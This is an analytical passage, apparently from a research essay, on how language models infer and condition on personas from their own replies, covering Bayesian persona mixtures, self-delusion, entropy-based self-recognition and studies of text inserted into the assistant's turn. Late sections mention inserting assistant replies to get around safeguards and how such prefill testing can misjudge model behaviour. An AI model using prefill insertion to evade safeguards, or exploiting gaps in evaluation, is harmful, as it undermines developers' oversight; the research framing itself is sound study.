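Bigelow and colleagues studied personas directly. They filled the context with yes-or-no answers that a certain character would give, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning, and measured how probable it was that the model's next answer would also fit the character. They then fitted this equation to the results:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

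The constant $b$ represents the starting odds, $N$ is the number of answers in the context, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence. The number $m$ is the strength of activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the network's internal state to push it towards a character. In this account, steering changes the starting odds and the answers supply evidence.

With up to 128 answers in the context, the equation fitted very well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted how many answers would make the character more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

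The fit departs from textbook updating in its exponent, $\alpha$. If every answer were independent evidence, $\alpha$ would be zero and each answer would move the log odds by the same amount. Bigelow and colleagues needed a positive $\alpha$, which makes later answers count for less. With invented values of $b = -4$ and $\gamma = 1$ and no steering, the character would overtake the alternative after 4 answers if $\alpha$ were 0, but only after 16 if it were 0.5.

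Such a discount may be sensible, because statements from one personality questionnaire overlap a lot, and the twentieth expression of contempt for other people reveals little that the first nineteen didn't. But the network could also be giving too little weight to independent evidence, which would produce the same curve.

The experiment shows that evidence about a persona accumulates in a regular way, but it doesn't test for a martingale. The researchers supplied every answer in the context, and all of them fitted the character, so the model never conditioned on its own samples or had to weigh conflicting evidence. The equation also describes averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave less regularly. *Stories in Space* (2026), which extends the Bayesian account to free-form text, notes that a model's behaviour can change much less linearly and more idiosyncratically there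 than with lists of examples.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* comes closer to measuring persona weights, because it reads each persona's share from the network's internal state as statements accumulate. The main figures come from the layer where the matching persona stood out most, which makes the result look stronger, but the paper reports that the findings also hold at the layer Bigelow and colleagues had analysed. Here too, the experimenters supplied the statements in the context.

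Researchers could turn this into a martingale test by letting the model write the statements itself, reading the shares after each one and averaging them over many runs. They would first need to show that the shares are on the same scale as probabilities. Suppose the internal reading for Erratic in Model X were the square of its weight. The reading would start at 0.25 and, after one reply, average 0.75 × 1/9 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.33. The model would appear to drift towards Erratic even though it was updating perfectly.

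### Which models the tests cover

All of these experiments used models that are older or much smaller than the leading assistants in use in October 2026. Falck and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models from 2023. Kim and colleagues, like Bigelow and colleagues, used models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of them with fewer than 10 billion. He and colleagues used larger systems, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but those have successors, and the researchers say they didn't systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

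It's unclear whether current assistants would do better or worse. The smallest GPT-3 failed even the short coin runs that the largest one passed, so capability seems to help. But GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3, which fits the suggestion that post-training hurts. Current assistants are more capable and have also had more post-training, and we can't tell from these results which effect is stronger.

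### What follows from a failed test

If a model's persona weights aren't a martingale, the exact results don't apply to it. A persona with a starting weight of 0.02 might take over in more than 2% of conversations, or in fewer. A failed test alone doesn't show which, and it doesn't show that the model drifts towards bad personas.

Different mistakes push Model X in different directions. Suppose it still treats a rude reply as proof that Erratic is writing, but miscounts the polite ones:

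| How the model counts polite replies | Average chance that the third reply is rude | Conversations that ever turn rude |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.25 | 50% |
| Each one counts as two | 0.18 | 35% |
| Each one counts as half | 0.30 | 71% |
| $n$ of them count as $\sqrt{n}$ | 0.27 | 86% |

Only the correct version passes the test. Overcounting favours Steady and undercounting favours Erratic. The square-root rule is the kind of discount that Bigelow and colleagues found, but its exponent of $\alpha = 0.5$ is invented. If a real model applied this rule to its own replies, and the replies were independent evidence, most long conversations would end with Erratic. The Waluigi argument predicted something close to this, but here the cause is a specific error in weighing evidence, which someone would have to demonstrate.

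Knowing how a model misweights its own replies isn't always enough to predict which persona it will drift towards. Suppose one persona is polite in 80% of its replies and the other in 20%, and both start with equal weight. Because the two are symmetric, a model that counted each reply as half a reply would favour neither on average. A claim that self-conditioning pulls a model towards a particular persona therefore requires measuring that persona's share across many runs.

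The size of the violation matters as well as its direction. Suppose a persona starts with weight $w$ and its expected weight rises by at most $\epsilon$ with each reply. The stopping argument behind Ville's inequality still works, except that the average weight can now grow to $w + n\epsilon$ after $n$ replies. The probability that the persona's weight has reached a level $a$ by then is therefore at most

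$$\frac{w + n\epsilon}{a}$$

For Erratic in Model Y, with a starting weight of 0.02, a level of 0.9 and a drift of 0.001 per reply, the bound is 0.03 after ten replies, 0.08 after fifty and 0.58 after five hundred. With a drift that small, the exact theory is a good guide to a short chat but nearly useless for a very long one. The coin and multiple-choice experiments don't give a value of $\epsilon$ for personas, because they measured drift in other predictions.

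## Deciding whether a generated line reveals a persona or creates one

A model can pass every martingale test and still draw a false conclusion from its own text. Suppose an assistant with no access to delivery records writes "Your parcel arrived yesterday, you idiot." In later replies, it will probably stay rude and assume that the parcel arrived. Staying rude is reasonable, because the assistant's character in this conversation is now rude. But the assistant was guessing about the parcel, and writing the guess down didn't make it more likely to be true. Ortega and colleagues call this kind of mistake self-delusion. A model samples an action from its own predictions, then conditions on it as if someone better informed had chosen it.

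### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model learns to predict records of these games, which show the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand. In 1,000 games, the expert opens box 1 about 500 times and finds the prize there each time. The model therefore learns, correctly, that a prize always follows when the expert opens a box.

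Now the model plays in the expert's place. It has no information about the prize, so it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random. If it picks box 1 and conditions on that choice, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{opens 1}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1$$

The model now predicts the prize with certainty, just as it would have if it had picked box 2, but it wins only half of its games.

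The do-operator, a notation from the theory of causation, marks a variable that someone has set from outside instead of merely observing. To condition on the opening of box 1, we keep the 500 games in which the expert opened it and ignore the rest. To intervene, we open box 1 in all 1,000 games, wherever the prize is, and find it in 500 of them. The prize's location no longer influences which box gets opened, so the opening is no evidence about the location:

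$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{do}(\text{opens 1})) = P(\text{prize in 1}) = \tfrac12$$

$$P(\text{wins} \mid \text{do}(\text{opens 1})) = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$$

Checking the martingale property would not reveal the mistake, because the model's probability for box 1 goes from 1/2 to 1 or 0 with equal chance, so its average stays at 1/2. The model is overconfident in every game, but not in a consistent direction.

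Feedback from the world may not correct the error either. In a longer example, one of five levers pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model pulls lever 3 and conditions on having done so, the odds that lever 3 is the best, against any other lever, rise sixfold. If the pull then pays nothing, those odds are divided by only three, so they still end up doubled, and the model's probability that lever 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, only the payout counts, and the probability falls to 0.08. Ortega and colleagues print three runs of each kind. In one run with conditioning, the model pulled the same wrong lever 19 times out of 20 and won five times. In all three runs with interventions, the model ended up pulling mostly the best lever.

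They extend the argument to language models, where the hidden variable is anything the human writers knew or intended but left out of the text. The user's words should count as observations, and the model's own words as interventions. They expect this distinction to matter little when the rest of the context reveals the hidden variable. For example, an assistant that can see the tracking record doesn't need to guess about the parcel.

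### When the text comes first

To work out the effect of an intervention, we have to know what causes what. Ortega and colleagues note that the answer changes if the order is reversed, so that a stagehand waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box. Choosing box 1 then causes the prize to be there, so conditioning and intervening both correctly give certainty that the prize is in box 1.

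The remark matters for personas because a single line can bear on several things at once, and their causal relations to the line differ. Take the rude sentence about the parcel:

| What the line bears on | Existed before the line? | Influenced the line? | What follows from the model having written it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the parcel arrived | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Which persona is speaking in this conversation | Not definitely | Only as one possibility among several | The line helps to settle it |
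| How readily the model produces rude personas | Yes | Yes | The line is evidence for an observer |

The parcel is like the prize in the original game, and so are the authorship of a research paper and whether an assistant ran the tests it claims to have run. A reader can sometimes learn such facts from a model, because a model whose training text contained the right answer will tend to write it. But the model gains no new information by conditioning on the sentence it wrote, because that sentence came from parameters and context it already had.

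Models can nevertheless rely heavily on unsupported sentences in their own reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), experimenters interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid and, without changing the grid, added a sentence saying its second-choice move was correct. That move became the top choice every time when the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when the probability was 0.95 or more. Since the experimenters wrote the sentence, the result shows how much weight the model gives to text in that position, but not how often the model misleads itself.

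The persona is like the prize that the stagehand places afterwards, because on the simulator view no particular rude speaker existed before the words "you idiot". The model keeps the character consistent by conditioning on those words, so treating its own replies as interventions would be a mistake here. If Model X, the even mixture of Steady and Erratic, did not update on its own replies, the persona weights would stay at 0.5 and every reply would be rude with probability 1/4, whatever came before. This would create a third character who is rude a quarter of the time, instead of Steady or Erratic. Ortega and colleagues say that a model must treat all its past actions as interventions. That is good advice for facts hidden from the model, but their own remark about causal order explains why it doesn't apply to a character that the text creates.

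Training fixed the model's dispositions, including its starting weights, before the conversation began. The parcel's location was also fixed beforehand, but it had no effect on the line, whereas a disposition helps cause it. An observer choosing between Models X and Y should therefore update on a rude first reply, raising the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.96. If a tester typed the rude reply into the assistant's turn, the probability should stay at 0.5.

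A line that describes a disposition is harder to interpret as evidence. If a model writes "I was trained to be rude," that is good evidence that it sometimes writes such sentences, but much weaker evidence that anyone trained it to be rude, because a rude character might say this even if no one had.

### Looking for an earlier choice

All this assumes that the model had not picked a persona before writing the line. The twenty-questions example from Shanahan and colleagues suggests that it need not have. When the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot can name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Both replies follow the same text, so that text cannot have fixed the object. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) likens the example to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of the game, in which the answer emerges from the questions.

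A tester can learn whether a model drew its persona at the start by regenerating replies from the same point in a conversation, but not by reading finished conversations. After three polite replies from Model X, the next is rude with probability 1/18. Suppose the tester generates that next reply twice from the same context. If one persona has been in place since the start, it writes both replies, and the probability that both are rude is 1/9 × 1/4, or 1/36. If the model draws each reply separately, that probability is 1/18 × 1/18, or 1/324.

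Getting the same answer every time doesn't prove that the model made a choice during the game. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number, repeating each question 200 times. One version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in about 60% of trials at temperature 1 and about 90% at temperature 0.1. Training had given the model this preference for 7 before the game started.

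Huang and colleagues also added up each model's probabilities of saying "yes" across all ten numbers. For an honest player with one number in mind, the total must be 1. For 11 of the 17 models it was close to 0, meaning that they denied every number. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models held no number. But a perfect predictor of honest players would also have a total of 1 without holding a number, because it would say yes to each number as often as such players choose it. The 11 models therefore lacked a secret number and also fell short of this predictor. A total near 1 can also be a coincidence. The same version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 with ten numbers, 2.18 with three and 0 with thirty.

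*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model keeps the same secret target throughout a guessing game. The model had to pick one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions from a second model. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy what the target was. The named target changed at least once in 94 to 100% of games. Depending on the model and the task, it changed on 11 to 100% of turns. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's internal belief.

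Shkolnikov (2026), in the single-author preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, replies that there may have been no belief to drift. Shkolnikov told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten options and respond only with "DONE". The text up to that point is the same in every run, so the network is in the same state whichever option it names later. The later answers were spread across all ten options, and repeated questions produced the same kind of drift that Luo and colleagues saw. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave 8 a probability of about 99.9%, and the drift almost disappeared.

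Shkolnikov's reading is the better one, because even an ideal predictor would drift in this game. Suppose it gives 7 a probability of 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.7 over the five even numbers. 7 is the most probable number, but if someone asks whether the number is odd, the most probable answer is no, which eliminates 7. An even number then becomes the most probable, even though the predictor has made no mistake.

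Shkolnikov also let the models name an option at random and left that answer in the conversation. The models' later answers agreed with it in about 99% of branches. This comes close to showing directly that text can settle something that was previously open, though an option number is much simpler than a character. When Shkolnikov asked for reasons, the models gave reasons for the option they had already named. Likewise, an assistant may come up with its reasons for being rude only after it has been rude.

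*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives a general argument for why a chatbot can't hold a secret word. Suppose the letters so far fit both "cake" and "lake", and the user guesses C. The correct reply is yes for "cake" and no for "lake". A model that sees only the public conversation has the same probabilities for its reply whichever word is secret, so it can't be reliably correct for both.

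To test whether a model had committed to a secret word, researchers stopped games of Hangman after four turns and copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the word, and in the others they asked about five possible words, including the one just revealed. Four open models confirmed the revealed word and rejected the rest in only 2 to 12% of games. Hidden reasoning doesn't help in ordinary chat software, because the software discards it between turns. When the researchers had the models rewrite a private note at every turn and kept it in the context, the models gave consistent answers in 76 to 100% of games. An assistant could use such a note to commit to a persona, and a user reading the public conversation would not see the commitment.

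The argument rules out a word chosen afresh for each game, but not a word fixed by training, since a model that always played "jazz" would be consistent. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied 21 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to hint at one secret word without ever writing it. The method found regions of the network's internal activity that appeared only after fine-tuning. In 17 of the versions, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its four closest matches. A persona firmly installed by training is more like these secret words than like the objects in twenty questions, because it exists before the conversation and its replies are evidence about it.

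Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about how a secret object compared with others in size, weight and similar properties. It answered them all without contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games, and the contradictions came after about 75 questions on average. It is therefore fair to say that each object fits the earlier answers in a short game, but not in a very long one.

### Removing the delusion by further training

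Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) show in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that a model can unlearn self-delusion by training on the real results of its own actions. Their test used a padlock with 15 switches, where the first ten positions of the code were the same in every game and the last five changed at random. They trained a small network on records of experts who always knew the whole code. The network learned that the lock opens once an expert has finished flipping switches. When it played by itself, it had to guess the last five positions, but it still expected the lock to open.

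They then trained the network further on its own attempts, labelling the unsuccessful ones as failures. The delusion score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and true chances of the lock opening, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Being certain of something that has a one in four chance of happening gives a score of 1.39. The network's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training mostly removed false confidence and added little skill.

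The prize-or-frog game shows why this works. If the model plays 1,000 games, it wins about 500, and a model trained on those records learns that opening box 1 wins the prize half of the time. The records must include the real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that simply adding a model's text back into its training data will confirm the model's delusions. Training on more lines like "Your parcel arrived yesterday" helps only if the records also show whether the parcel arrived.

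The same training wouldn't stop a model from conditioning on its persona. Suppose Model X trains on many of its own conversations, unfiltered. In those conversations, rude replies are less common after polite ones, in exactly the proportions X already predicts, so there is no error for training to correct. Training on real outcomes can therefore remove the false inference about the parcel without removing the inference about the speaker.

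Douglas and colleagues also describe an error in which the hidden variable is the identity of the player. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half of the time, and everything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and then has to predict the moves of a player who will win. It starts with a diamond only a third of the time, because most players who started that way later chose a heart and lost. But after a first diamond the model always predicts two more, so starting with a diamond would always win. The model chooses its first move as if a random player would make the other two, although it will make them itself.

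Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, and prove that repeated training on the model's own winning games removes it in the limit. In the card game, each round of training doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability goes from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Their results for noughts and crosses were mixed. After two rounds of further training, a small network's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and was predicting winning play, but its measured incoherence didn't fall. This is compatible with the proof, which doesn't cover the first few rounds. Both experiments used small networks and simple games, and Douglas and colleagues name full-scale language models as a next step.

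## Allowing for who wrote the text in the context

Ortega and colleagues advise that a model should treat its own words differently from the user's, which requires some way of telling them apart. A pure predictor estimates what usually follows a given text, and its estimate is the same whether the model, a user or a tester wrote that text.

Every language model calculates its probabilities from the tokens in the context, and those tokens carry no record of where they came from. If a tester types the reply that a model would have written, with the same labels around it, the model continues exactly as it would have after its own reply. A model can therefore recognise its own writing only from the writing itself, for example because the style or choice of topic is typical of it.

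### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 nats when two tokens each have probability one half. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that entropy is three to four times lower when post-trained models continue their own text than when they continue text from other sources.

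Some of the paper's comparisons vary several things at once. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages, but web pages differ from chat replies in many ways besides who wrote them. A better-controlled test used five post-trained models from different developers. Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and then read all five sets of answers, placed where its own reply would go. Every model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written. If Llama's answers were just easier to predict, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on those.

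The base version of Llama showed no such preference when it read the same answers. That comparison is slightly uneven, because the post-trained version had written the "own" text. A test on OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, avoids the problem, since the researchers tested a copy from each stage of training on answers that the same copy had written:

| Stage of OLMo-3 training | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
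|---|---|
| Base model | Practically no difference |
| After training on example replies | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| After training on preferred and rejected replies | Lower everywhere |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower everywhere, by a wider margin |

The gap appeared before the reinforcement learning stage, the only one in which the model practises on its own output. G. and Lindsey found this surprising, and suggest that training a model on only one speaker's lines may be enough to produce the gap. The gap also grew with model size, from practically nothing at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The claim of a three- to fourfold difference therefore can't apply to the smallest models.

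### How much low surprise could explain

A model can be less uncertain after its own text than after someone else's without detecting who wrote it. If each reply is classed only as polite or rude, Model X, the even mixture of Steady and Erratic, has an entropy of 0.56 nats before its first reply. After a reply of its own, its entropy averages 0.51 nats. After a reply inserted by a tester, who tosses a coin to choose between polite and rude, it averages 0.57. In both cases Model X applies Bayes' rule only to the content of the reply. The averages differ because its own replies are polite more often than the tester's, and a polite reply leaves it less uncertain about what comes next.

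G. and Lindsey found a related effect in real networks. They took a fixed context, added one token that was more or less surprising, and measured how the entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

$S$ is the surprise of the added token (minus the logarithm of its probability), and $\Delta H$ is the change in the entropy $H$. When a model samples from its own unaltered probabilities, $S$ equals $H$ on average, so the first term averages zero. Text by another writer usually contains more unexpected tokens, which raise the entropy. The slope $a$ was similar in the base and post-trained models. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero for both models on web text. It was strongly negative for the post-trained model in a chat, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

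The researchers could also raise or lower the entropy by altering the network's internal record of how surprising the latest token was. They caution that part of the gap could arise because post-training makes the model confident in the assistant's turn, so its replies contain few surprises, which makes it more confident still. None of this requires the network to represent that it wrote the text. "Recognition" is a fair name for the result if it means only that the model responds differently to its own writing, but the entropy gap is weak evidence of anything like self-knowledge.

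### Committing to a topic before the first word

Post-trained models also settle much of a reply's content before they write any of it. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each. For all eight, the post-trained model's choice of topic was far more consistent than the base model's.

This is a strong preference from training, like GPT-4o's for the number 7, rather than a private choice made afresh in each conversation.

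Text that conflicts with the preferred topic makes the model less certain. The researchers took openings that Llama had written for specific requests, such as "Haggis is" for a request to describe haggis, and placed them at the start of its reply to the open-ended request. Entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same opening followed its original request. In the base model, entropy was lower with the open-ended request, perhaps because the opening narrowed down the question.

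Llama could also report such insertions when asked. The researchers told it there was an even chance that they had written the start of its answer, and asked whether they had. A network stores intermediate results for every token it reads and uses them as it writes, so the researchers swapped some of these results to find out what Llama's reply depended on. They let Llama choose a food itself, then replaced the stored results for the open-ended request with those for the request about haggis. Llama then tended to report, wrongly, that someone else had begun its answer. The researchers could produce this error in all eight subjects, although the best moment for the swap varied. The opposite swap, after a real insertion, nearly eliminated correct reports in four of the five subjects tested and greatly reduced them in the fifth.

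The verdict therefore depends on whether the answer fits what the model was disposed to say. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the network makes this comparison when it has to report. Swapping only the internal record of surprise and entropy didn't change the verdict, while swapping the rest had the full effect. The explicit report and the automatic drop in entropy therefore appear to rely on separate mechanisms, at least in this one model.

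### Recognising a character

The same network can play many characters, and which text it identifies as its own depends on the character it is playing. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* had Llama write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Llama then had to identify whether it had written the summaries, both as each character and as the ordinary Assistant.

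When acting as the Assistant, the model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written the Assistant's summaries. It gave 0.89 for the librarian persona's summaries and only 0.05 for the pirate persona's, although the same network had written all of them. It also claimed to have written summaries by the base model. An observer who asks a model "did you write this?" is therefore likely to learn whether the text sounds like the current persona.

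Low surprise can't be the only basis for these answers. Llama's entropy was very low on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, but it still answered that it hadn't written them.

For distinctive characters such as the pirate and the dragon, the best predictor of whether they would claim to have written a text was how much lower its entropy was for that character than for the Assistant. The paper also tried each of the 22 characters in place of the Assistant as the baseline. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant ranked among the best three of the 23 candidates. This resembles a Bayesian comparison between two possible authors, the current character and the Assistant. It would explain how the pirate could claim the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, since a pirate may be a more plausible author of dragon talk than the Assistant, even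 if a dragon is more plausible still. The dragon claimed the pirate's summaries with a probability of only 0.30, so the comparison doesn't always favour the current character. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, and the paper presents the Bayesian reading as speculation.

The paper's test of surprise at text written in three roles also shows how quickly the context can make up for a missing instruction. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times higher with a general assistant prompt than with the role's own prompt. By the 80th token, the ratio was much smaller. These are running averages that still include the surprising early tokens, so surprise at the current token probably fell faster than the averages did.

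### Whether newer models notice inserted text

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies of self-recognition disagree. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to identify which of ten models had written a passage, and did little better than chance. This is harder than distinguishing a model's own reply from inserted text, because it requires information about how nine other models write.

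In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent systems. They collected harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether to choose indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text in the assistant's turn that argued for the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that was its own. With more help from the prompt, it identified up to 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

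Models also often returned to their usual preference without identifying the insertion. When Wang and colleagues inserted a whole earlier reply, Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases. Across models, how well a model detected insertions was almost unrelated to how strongly it tended to resist them. An unfamiliar style mainly affected detection, while resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted opinion contradicted the model's usual one. A mixture predictor could show this pattern of resistance without detecting any insertion, if nearly all of its personas preferred indie games and one contrary remark was weak evidence against those personas.

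Some apparent recognition had ordinary causes. In one set of transcripts, testing software had left hidden formatting marks in another model's replies, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence. Some models were also more likely to claim a programming session as their own if it had succeeded. When asked only to continue a conversation that contained a replaced reply, models almost never mentioned the replacement.

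### Errors placed in a model's history

If a model treats the assistant's earlier turns as evidence about the assistant, mistakes in those turns should lead to more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this with very simple arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave a model a list of words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. An answer counted as correct if it added the right number to the model's previous total, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong.

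The researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves, with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. Smaller models were less accurate there than at the first turn even when the whole history was correct, so length alone causes some decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Greater size reduced the decline from length but not the decline from errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after a correct history but still got worse as the researchers added errors.

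Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, although the models hadn't made the errors themselves. Suppose a model is a mixture of a careful persona, which gets 1% of its answers wrong, and a careless one, which gets 30% wrong and has a starting weight of 0.05. The first answer is wrong with probability 0.025. If a tester inserts one wrong answer, the weight of the careless persona rises to 0.61, and the next answer is wrong with probability 0.19. But when the model writes all of its own answers, its average error rate stays at 0.025 on every turn, because the many correct answers each lower the risk slightly, which offsets the large increase after an occasional error. The experiment with inserted errors therefore shows how strongly a model reacts to an error, but can't show that its own errors make it deteriorate on average.

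Other studies used text that the models had written. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models continued radio dialogues from either their own earlier messages or the real controller's. The study found no difference in overall performance under light instructions, but under one overloaded prompt the models did far worse with their own messages. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a handoff that it handled correctly once the true history was restored. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that steps in models' own reasoning were wrong 8.9% of the time after an error and 3.1% after a correct step. Some of that difference may arise because hard problems produce successive errors even when one error doesn't cause the next.

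Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the running-total task for Qwen3 models trained to reason at length. At the hundredth turn, they were equally accurate however many of the earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step didn't help.

This protection doesn't extend to every task. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a difficult problem together with a wrong solution, usually by another model, and told them to check it first. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On one set of competition problems, the open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 stayed at about 88%, though it lost six points on another set. The models in the running-total task could ignore their earlier answers and recalculate,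 whereas here the instructions required them to read the wrong solution.

Whether a model corrects an error depends partly on whether the error is labelled as the user's or the assistant's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, in either the user's message or the assistant's own turn. On average, 14 open models without special training in reasoning recovered from errors 64.5% less often when the errors were in the assistant's turn. Tsui inserted the errors in both cases, so the difference comes from the label and position, not from who actually wrote the text. A pure predictor could behave this way too, because the label is part of its context and the example replies used in post-training rarely show an assistant correcting itself.

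### What inserted text can tell an observer

Developers and testers often insert replies that a model didn't write, to see how it behaves in situations it seldom reaches by itself. Others do so to get around its safeguards. The result is direct evidence of how the model responds to the inserted text, but its value as evidence about fresh conversations depends on how often the model would have written that text itself.

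Suppose a tester doesn't know whether Model X or Model Y is running. Erratic has a starting weight of 0.5 in X and 0.02 in Y. The tester inserts one reply in the assistant's turn and lets the model write the next:

| Chance of a rude reply | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| First reply of a fresh conversation | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Next reply, after an inserted polite one | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Next reply, after an inserted rude one | 0.5 | 0.5 |

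If the tester inserts a rude reply, both models behave identically afterwards, because Steady could not have written it. The tester could run this test a thousand times, find that half of the replies are rude, and learn nothing about which model is running. If the tester inserts a polite reply instead, the two models still behave very differently, so a rude reply after it would be strong evidence for X.

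To get from such a test to fresh conversations, the tester needs a second number:

$$P(\text{first two rude}) = P(\text{first rude}) \times P(\text{second rude} \mid \text{first rude})$$

The insertion measures only the last factor, which is 0.5 for both models. The product is 0.125 for X and 0.005 for Y, and the entire difference comes from the factor the tester skipped.

Real insertions cause a further problem because they seldom read like the model's own writing. A model may behave well after an inserted threat because the threat is out of character, but behave worse after a threat it wrote in its own style. Wang and colleagues warn that this could lead developers to overestimate how well a model behaves. Developers can also underestimate it if a clumsy insertion confuses the model or suggests a persona it would never have adopted unprompted.

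A tester can avoid this mismatch by starting from a conversation in which the model was rude on its own. If the tester copies the whole context exactly, including any hidden instructions and retained reasoning, the network can't distinguish the copy from the original. New replies from the copy show how the model behaves after its own rudeness, but not how often it becomes rude in the first place.

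## Choosing between many fresh conversations and one long one

A tester who wants to know how often a model becomes rude by itself has to start new conversations. Each conversation takes effort to set up and each reply costs money, so the tester must decide how many conversations to run and how long to continue each one. Many short conversations are usually better for measuring starting weights, but some things appear only in longer ones.

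### The same replies in different arrangements

The observer again starts at even odds between Model X and Model Y, the two mixtures of Steady and Erratic. Ten polite replies in one conversation lower the probability of X to 0.34. Suppose the ten polite replies come instead from ten fresh conversations of one reply each. Each is polite with probability 0.75 under X and 0.99 under Y, so

$$P(X \mid \text{ten polite openings}) = \frac{0.75^{10}}{0.75^{10} + 0.99^{10}} \approx 0.06$$

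| Design, if every reply is polite | Probability under X | Probability under Y | Observer's probability for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation of 10 replies | 0.5005 | 0.980 | 0.34 |
| Ten conversations of 1 reply | 0.056 | 0.904 | 0.06 |
| One conversation of 100 replies | 0.5000 | 0.980 | 0.34 |
| Ten conversations of 10 replies | 0.00099 | 0.817 | 0.001 |
| A hundred conversations of 1 reply | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.366 | below 10⁻¹² |

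Ten replies from separate conversations are better evidence here than a hundred consecutive replies from one. They are also more likely to expose X. If X is running, ten one-reply conversations include at least one rude reply 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a single ten-reply conversation.

A rude reply is weaker evidence when it comes with many polite conversations. A rude reply in a single conversation raises the probability of X to 0.96. One rude reply among ten fresh conversations raises it only to 0.67, because the nine polite openings are evidence for Y.

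Longer conversations can still be worthwhile if each one takes a lot of work to start, for instance because a person has to prepare a role. To reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of Y, the observer needs either 17 polite conversations of one reply each or 7 polite conversations of ten replies each. The longer conversations require 70 replies in total, about four times as many.

### Why one conversation counts as one draw

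Models X and Y contain the same two personas and differ only in how often each one appears. Once we know which persona is writing a conversation, further replies can't help us choose between the models. Each conversation therefore gives us at most one draw from the starting weights.

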